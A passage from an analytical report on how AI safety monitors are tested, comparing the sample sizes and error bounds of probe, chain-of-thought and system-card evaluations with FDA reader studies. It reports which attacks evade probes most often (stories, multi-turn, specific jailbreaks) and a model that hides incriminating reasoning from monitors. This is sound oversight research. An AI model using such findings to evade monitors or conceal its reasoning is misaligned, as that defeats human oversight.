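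Two other FDA recommendations would apply to monitors. FDA recommends calculating recall and false-alarm rates from the decisions doctors actually make, such as whether to call a patient back, rather than from ratings converted into decisions later. For a monitor, this means measuring errors at the threshold the company will use. FDA also lets makers include extra diseased or difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the program performs on them.

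Device makers can use iMRMC, a free program from Gallas's group at FDA that estimates the variance of the AUROC from readers' scores and helps plan later studies. The American Statistical Association says MRMC tools are routine in pilot studies, main device trials and FDA's own reviews. But FDA warns in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether the listed tools suit any specific use, so a maker still has to defend its choice of analysis.

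#### A study with 17 radiologists

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested a commercial program at a hospital in Singapore. Seventeen radiologists read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer, then read them again with the program's help after a month's break, for a total of 17,000 readings. The labels came from biopsies or, for most of the women without cancer, from two years of follow-up.

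Goh and colleagues justify their number of cases by stating that the 95% interval for one radiologist's AUROC would be at most 0.227 wide. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives that width for 50 cancers and 50 other cases at an AUROC of 0.5. With the study's 250 of each, the interval is at most about 0.10 wide, so the study was more precise than they stated. They justify the number of readers by citing the advice in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* to use at least four.

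Neither argument shows that the study was large enough to detect the program's benefit, and it turned out not to be. The AUROC of the four senior residents rose by 0.027 (interval −0.014 to 0.068), and that of the nine junior residents rose by 0.008 (interval −0.011 to 0.027). Both groups read the same mammograms, but the interval for the four senior residents is more than twice as wide.

Goh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the program significantly improved residents' performance. The residents' recall did improve significantly, rising from 55% to 64% among the senior residents, but their AUROC, the study's main measure, did not. Medical practice doesn't prevent overstated conclusions, but the paper gives the intervals, so readers can judge what the evidence supports.

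In the Korean study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used variance estimates from earlier studies to calculate that they would need 239 cases for 85% power to detect a rise of 0.03 in AUROC. Six radiologists read 258 ultrasound scans with and without the AI program. The AUROC rose by 0.032 with the program, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.050.

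### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Among AI developers, Google DeepMind has published an unusually detailed test of a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. A positive is a harmful prompt from a user, not an unauthorised action by an agent. The results informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products.

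The researchers used 3,175 prompts for training and chose thresholds on separate validation data. They then tested on nine kinds of prompt that appeared in neither the training nor the validation data. For example, the harmless test prompts were all about coding, and none of the harmless validation prompts were. This is a harder test than a random split of one dataset, and closer to what a deployed monitor faces.

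The table shows results for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. The probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest average, so that a long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a short attack. The upper bounds are calculated from the published rates with the Clopper–Pearson method, assuming independent prompts.

| Test set | Prompts | Error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
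|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts | 33,132 | 0.7% false alarms | About 0.8% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 812 | 1.2% false alarms | 2.1% |
| Harmless questions about security | 149 | 6.7% false alarms | 11% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 61 | 11.5% false alarms | 21% |
| Short attacks | 431 | 8.6% missed | 11% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 231 | 3.0% missed | 5.6% |
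| Attacks spread over a conversation | 259 | 26% missed | 31% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 2.4% missed | 2.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 431 | 42% missed | 47% |

#### How many prompts there were

Several of these sample sizes are inferred from the published error rates. The paper's appendix lists 320 multi-turn test conversations without separating attacks from harmless ones. Every published false-alarm rate for these conversations is a multiple of 1/61, and every miss rate is a multiple of 1/259. Since 61 and 259 add up to 320, this suggests that the set contains 61 harmless conversations and 259 attacks.

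The lowest of those false-alarm rates among the probes in the main table, 1.64%, is therefore a single false alarm in 61 conversations (95% interval 0.04% to 8.8%). The selected probe raised seven false alarms (95% interval 5% to 22%). Even this difference between the two probes may be due to chance. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the selected probe also raised a false alarm on the conversation that the other probe flagged, and 0.07 if it didn't.

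For attacks inside very long prompts, the appendix lists 1,718 test cases, but the reported rates are consistent with 231. Kramár and colleagues say they removed most of the long prompts because these contained attacks from the training data. That was the right decision, but it makes the result less precise than the listed size suggests. An observed miss rate of 3.0% gives an upper bound on the true rate of 3.8% with 1,718 cases and 5.6% with 231.

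The 17,108 jailbreak prompts aren't independent either. The researchers applied a list of jailbreaks to every short attack in the test set. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt meant to defeat a model's safeguards. If there were 431 attacks, each appears in about 40 versions. If the correlation between versions of the same attack is 0.3, the effective sample size is about 1,360, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 2.6% to about 3.1%.

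An average miss rate over many jailbreaks can also hide one that the probe rarely catches. Suppose one of 40 jailbreaks defeated the probe on every attack and the other 39 never did. The average miss rate would be 2.5%, almost the same as the published 2.4%, but an attacker who knew that jailbreak would always succeed. Reporting a separate miss rate for each jailbreak would show whether this is the case.

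#### A hundred seeds and no error bars

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. This error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Choosing this seed rather than the median one lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Probe design mattered much more, with a gap of 3.9 points between the best design and a simple linear probe.

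The main table gives nine error rates and a weighted average for each of 16 classifiers, with no error bars. The three best designs trained only on short prompts have weighted errors of 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. Changing the random seed usually shifts the error by several times more than these gaps, so the order of the three is weak evidence of which design is best.

The researchers reach the same conclusion by a different method, resampling the seeds to find how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole search. Their selected probe beat the simple linear probe every time, but beat the two designs closest to it in performance only 51% and 48% of the time. They write that finding the single best design would take more seeds or a larger test set.

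This procedure is a good test of whether another round of training would change the winner, but it doesn't test whether another set of prompts would. A separate figure in the paper has error bars, which for probes include variation between seeds but not the choice of prompts. For the language-model monitors, which have no seeds to vary, the error bars include the choice of prompts. An MRMC analysis would combine both sources of variation for each probe, with seeds in the place of radiologists.

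Part of the variation from the choice of prompts cancels in comparisons, so leaving it out matters less there than in a claim about how many attacks the probe will miss.

Kramár and colleagues also note that, of the 100 seeds, the one that did best on the test data often did much better than the one they had picked. They suggest that better validation data might close the gap. Part of the gap is probably luck, as it is whenever someone picks the best of many noisy results.

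### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Tests of monitors that read written reasoning are usually smaller, because an expert often has to judge each case. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect after seeing the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer.

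The researchers developed the jury's instructions on 30 tasks and tested it on 59 others. After they removed uncertain labels, 171 analyses from the three models remained. People had judged 34 of these incorrect, but the jury called only 4 of them incorrect, all from the smallest model. In one case it missed, a model's explanation was that hidden characters could make a program write past the end of its memory, which the functions involved don't allow. All three jury members accepted the explanation.

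Thirty-four positives are enough to reject this monitor, though far too few to certify a good one. The jury missed 30 of them, so its miss rate is above 75% at 95% confidence if the analyses are independent. They are not fully independent, because the three models worked on the same tasks, but no plausible correction for this would make the jury acceptable. A company can therefore screen out poor monitors with a few dozen labels and run the larger test only on those that pass.

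Li and colleagues also addressed uncertainty in the labels, as FDA recommends, by having a second expert independently judge the analyses from one model. The two experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The jury still got fewer analyses exactly right against the second expert's labels than it would have by calling all of them correct.

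Their other test had the opposite result. Some questions came with a false hint that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, 11 in which the answer had changed and 11 in which it hadn't. By the zero-failure rule, no errors in 11 cases of each kind shows only that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are each below 24%. A rule that looked only at the final answer would also have been right every time, so the test didn't show that reading the reasoning helps.

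Li and colleagues use this result to illustrate a reporting standard. For each claim about oversight, developers state the property it concerns, the material the monitor received, and which steps in the argument have evidence. Li and colleagues mark the monitor's success on 22 cases as "supported" and approve its use "on cases like these". The standard makes developers name the population, which many reports leave out. It would be stronger if it also required a sample size and a bound, because success on 22 cases and success on 2,200 could both be marked "supported".

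#### A score that combines both errors

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different measure, which multiplies a monitor's recall by one minus its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju use the measure to track how easy two small models are to monitor during training.

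But the product doesn't distinguish missed detections from false alarms. A monitor with 72% recall and no false alarms scores 0.72, and so does one with 100% recall and a 28% false-alarm rate. With the company's 10,000 daily harmless runs, the second monitor would raise 2,800 false alarms a day.

The number of positives also depends on the model being tested. Xiong and colleagues add hints to questions and count an item as positive only if the hint changes the model's answer. They include a test if at least 5% of answers change. Their smallest set has 60 questions, so three positives would be enough if the model answered each question once. A monitor that caught all three could still have a true miss rate of 63%.

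Xiong and colleagues measure the early gain from training as the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the score at the start. These gains range from 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Picking the highest score exaggerates the gain. Comparing the starting score with the score at a step chosen in advance would avoid this.

### What system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and for customers.

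The two models are hard to compare because the number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices. With so many tasks, sampling error is probably a smaller problem. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that the card describes this decrease in monitorability as substantial.

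Suppose the monitor's recall was 80% on Sol and 60% on Astra. Ignoring false alarms, half as many flags on Astra would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third, not by half. A developer needs labeled positives from each model to distinguish a drop in misbehaviour from a drop in recall. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved than Sol. The company revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in all settings.

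The card gives 95% intervals for one set of results, on whether models refuse requests that use a fixed set of jailbreaks. Most medical reports would include such intervals too, but the intervals don't account for bias in how the test data were chosen, which FDA's advice is meant to prevent. OpenAI produced the prompts using attackers it had told to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models therefore score worse than they would on prompts chosen without regard to their weaknesses. A company that builds a test set from its old monitor's mistakes would give its new monitor the same unearned advantage.

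Developers sometimes describe error rates only relative to other models. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 cause fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. That comparison can help a customer choose a model, but to certify a false-positive rate, Anthropic would also have to report the rate, the number of harmless requests tested and where they came from, as it did for Claude Code's auto mode.

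### What the tests could certify

The table compares the two medical studies with six results on monitors, including two from earlier in the report. For the monitors, the last column gives 95% bounds or intervals, calculated by treating the tested models as fixed.

| Test | Positives | Negatives | Readers or monitored models | Source of the labels | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
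| Goh and colleagues | 250 | 250 | 17 radiologists | Biopsy or follow-up | AI changes senior residents' AUROC by −0.014 to 0.068 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 129 | 129 | 6 radiologists | Biopsy or follow-up | AI raises the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.050 |
| Kramár and colleagues, single prompts | 431 | 33,132 | 1 model | Experts for attacks, mostly sampled traffic for negatives | Miss rate below 11%, false-alarm rate below about 0.8% |
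| Kramár and colleagues, conversations | 259 | 61 | 1 model | Synthetic | Miss rate below 31%, false-alarm rate below 21% |
| Li and colleagues, security | 34 | 137 | 3 models | People | Miss rate above 75% |
| Li and colleagues, hints | 11 | 11 | 1 model | Computed from the answers | Miss rate and false-alarm rate each below 24% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 | 10,000 | Claude | Real incidents and ordinary traffic | Miss rate below 28%, false-alarm rate below 0.52% |
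| Yeadon and colleagues | 107 | 130 | 3 models | Physicists and two language models | Average balanced accuracy of 0.605 to 0.666 for these eight monitors |

No monitor in the table comes close to a certified miss rate of 1%, either because the test was too small or because the monitor missed too many positives. Anthropic's test had 52 positives, too few to certify 1% even with no misses. The Gemini probe was tested on 431 short attacks, enough to certify a miss rate below 1% if it had caught them all. It missed 37, so a larger test would only have measured its 8.6% miss rate more precisely.

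The 33,132 harmless prompts in the Gemini test, however, are enough to certify a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and one probe achieved it. The probe came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, this probe's false-alarm rate on those prompts was 0.05%, with an upper bound of about 0.08%. But it missed 47% of the attacks with known jailbreaks, compared with 11% under the usual weights.

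The medical studies also have more readers than the monitor tests have models. None of these monitor tests uses more than three models, which is too few to support a margin of 0.02 for models outside the test. This would matter less if developers repeated the test for each new model.

Developers could close some of the gap by publishing counts they already have. If the Gemini paper included the number of harmless conversations tested and the number of false alarms each probe raised, any reader could calculate a confidence interval, without a larger study or a new statistical method.

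### Is the comparison fair?

One good reason for AI developers not to copy medical practice exactly is that it is slow. The Singapore radiologists finished reading in August 2023, and the results appeared in November 2025. If a monitor test took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the tested models when the results came out. Li and colleagues note that stronger models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, came out after they submitted their paper and would probably make better monitors.

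Frequent model changes limit how long a certificate is useful, but they don't reduce the number of labels a claim requires. A company that replaces its model every few months needs a test it can repeat quickly, with new positives from each model. Medical software also changes, and the FDA counts new training data or a new algorithm as a modification. It has separate guidance on when modified software needs another clinical study.

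The second difference is that running a monitor costs far less than paying radiologists, so we might expect AI developers to run larger tests. They do for ordinary harmless traffic. The Gemini test had 33,132 harmless coding prompts, more than 60 times as many cases as the whole Singapore study. But it had only 61 harmless conversations that resembled attacks, although these were synthetic and more should have been cheap to make. Expert-labeled attacks are the expensive part, and AI tests of these are similar in size to the medical studies.

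The third reply is that most of these tests exist to compare methods. Kramár and colleagues wanted to know which probe designs cope with long prompts. A standard design missed 88% of the attacks inside very long prompts and the selected design missed 3%, a difference large enough to be convincing without a reader study. Li and colleagues wanted to show that a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs, and 34 positives were enough to show this.

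The reply works less well when the differences are small or when someone uses the results for another purpose. A developer that picks a probe from a comparison and deploys it has to estimate how many attacks the probe will miss. A miss rate in the comparison table, such as 8.6%, applies to one set of attacks at one threshold. The developer can't judge how far to rely on it without knowing the sample size and the source of the attacks.

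Medical device practice is too lenient a standard for safety monitors in one respect. Unlike tumours, people who attack AI models can read published results, change their methods and try again. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as stories. An attempt counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and produced an answer at least as harmful as the one from a version of Gemini without safety training. With the best attacker instructions they found, 26% of single attempts succeeded. If every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time.

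Requests differ in how vulnerable they are, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 26%. The researchers found that repeating the first kind of attack worked better than letting the attacker learn from its failures over several turns. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attack up to a given number. A certificate for a monitor that faces determined attackers should likewise treat each series of attempts as one trial, which the monitor passes only if it withstands them all. For a limit of 1%, the zero-failure rule then requires 299 independent series, the same as the number of single transcripts it would otherwise require.
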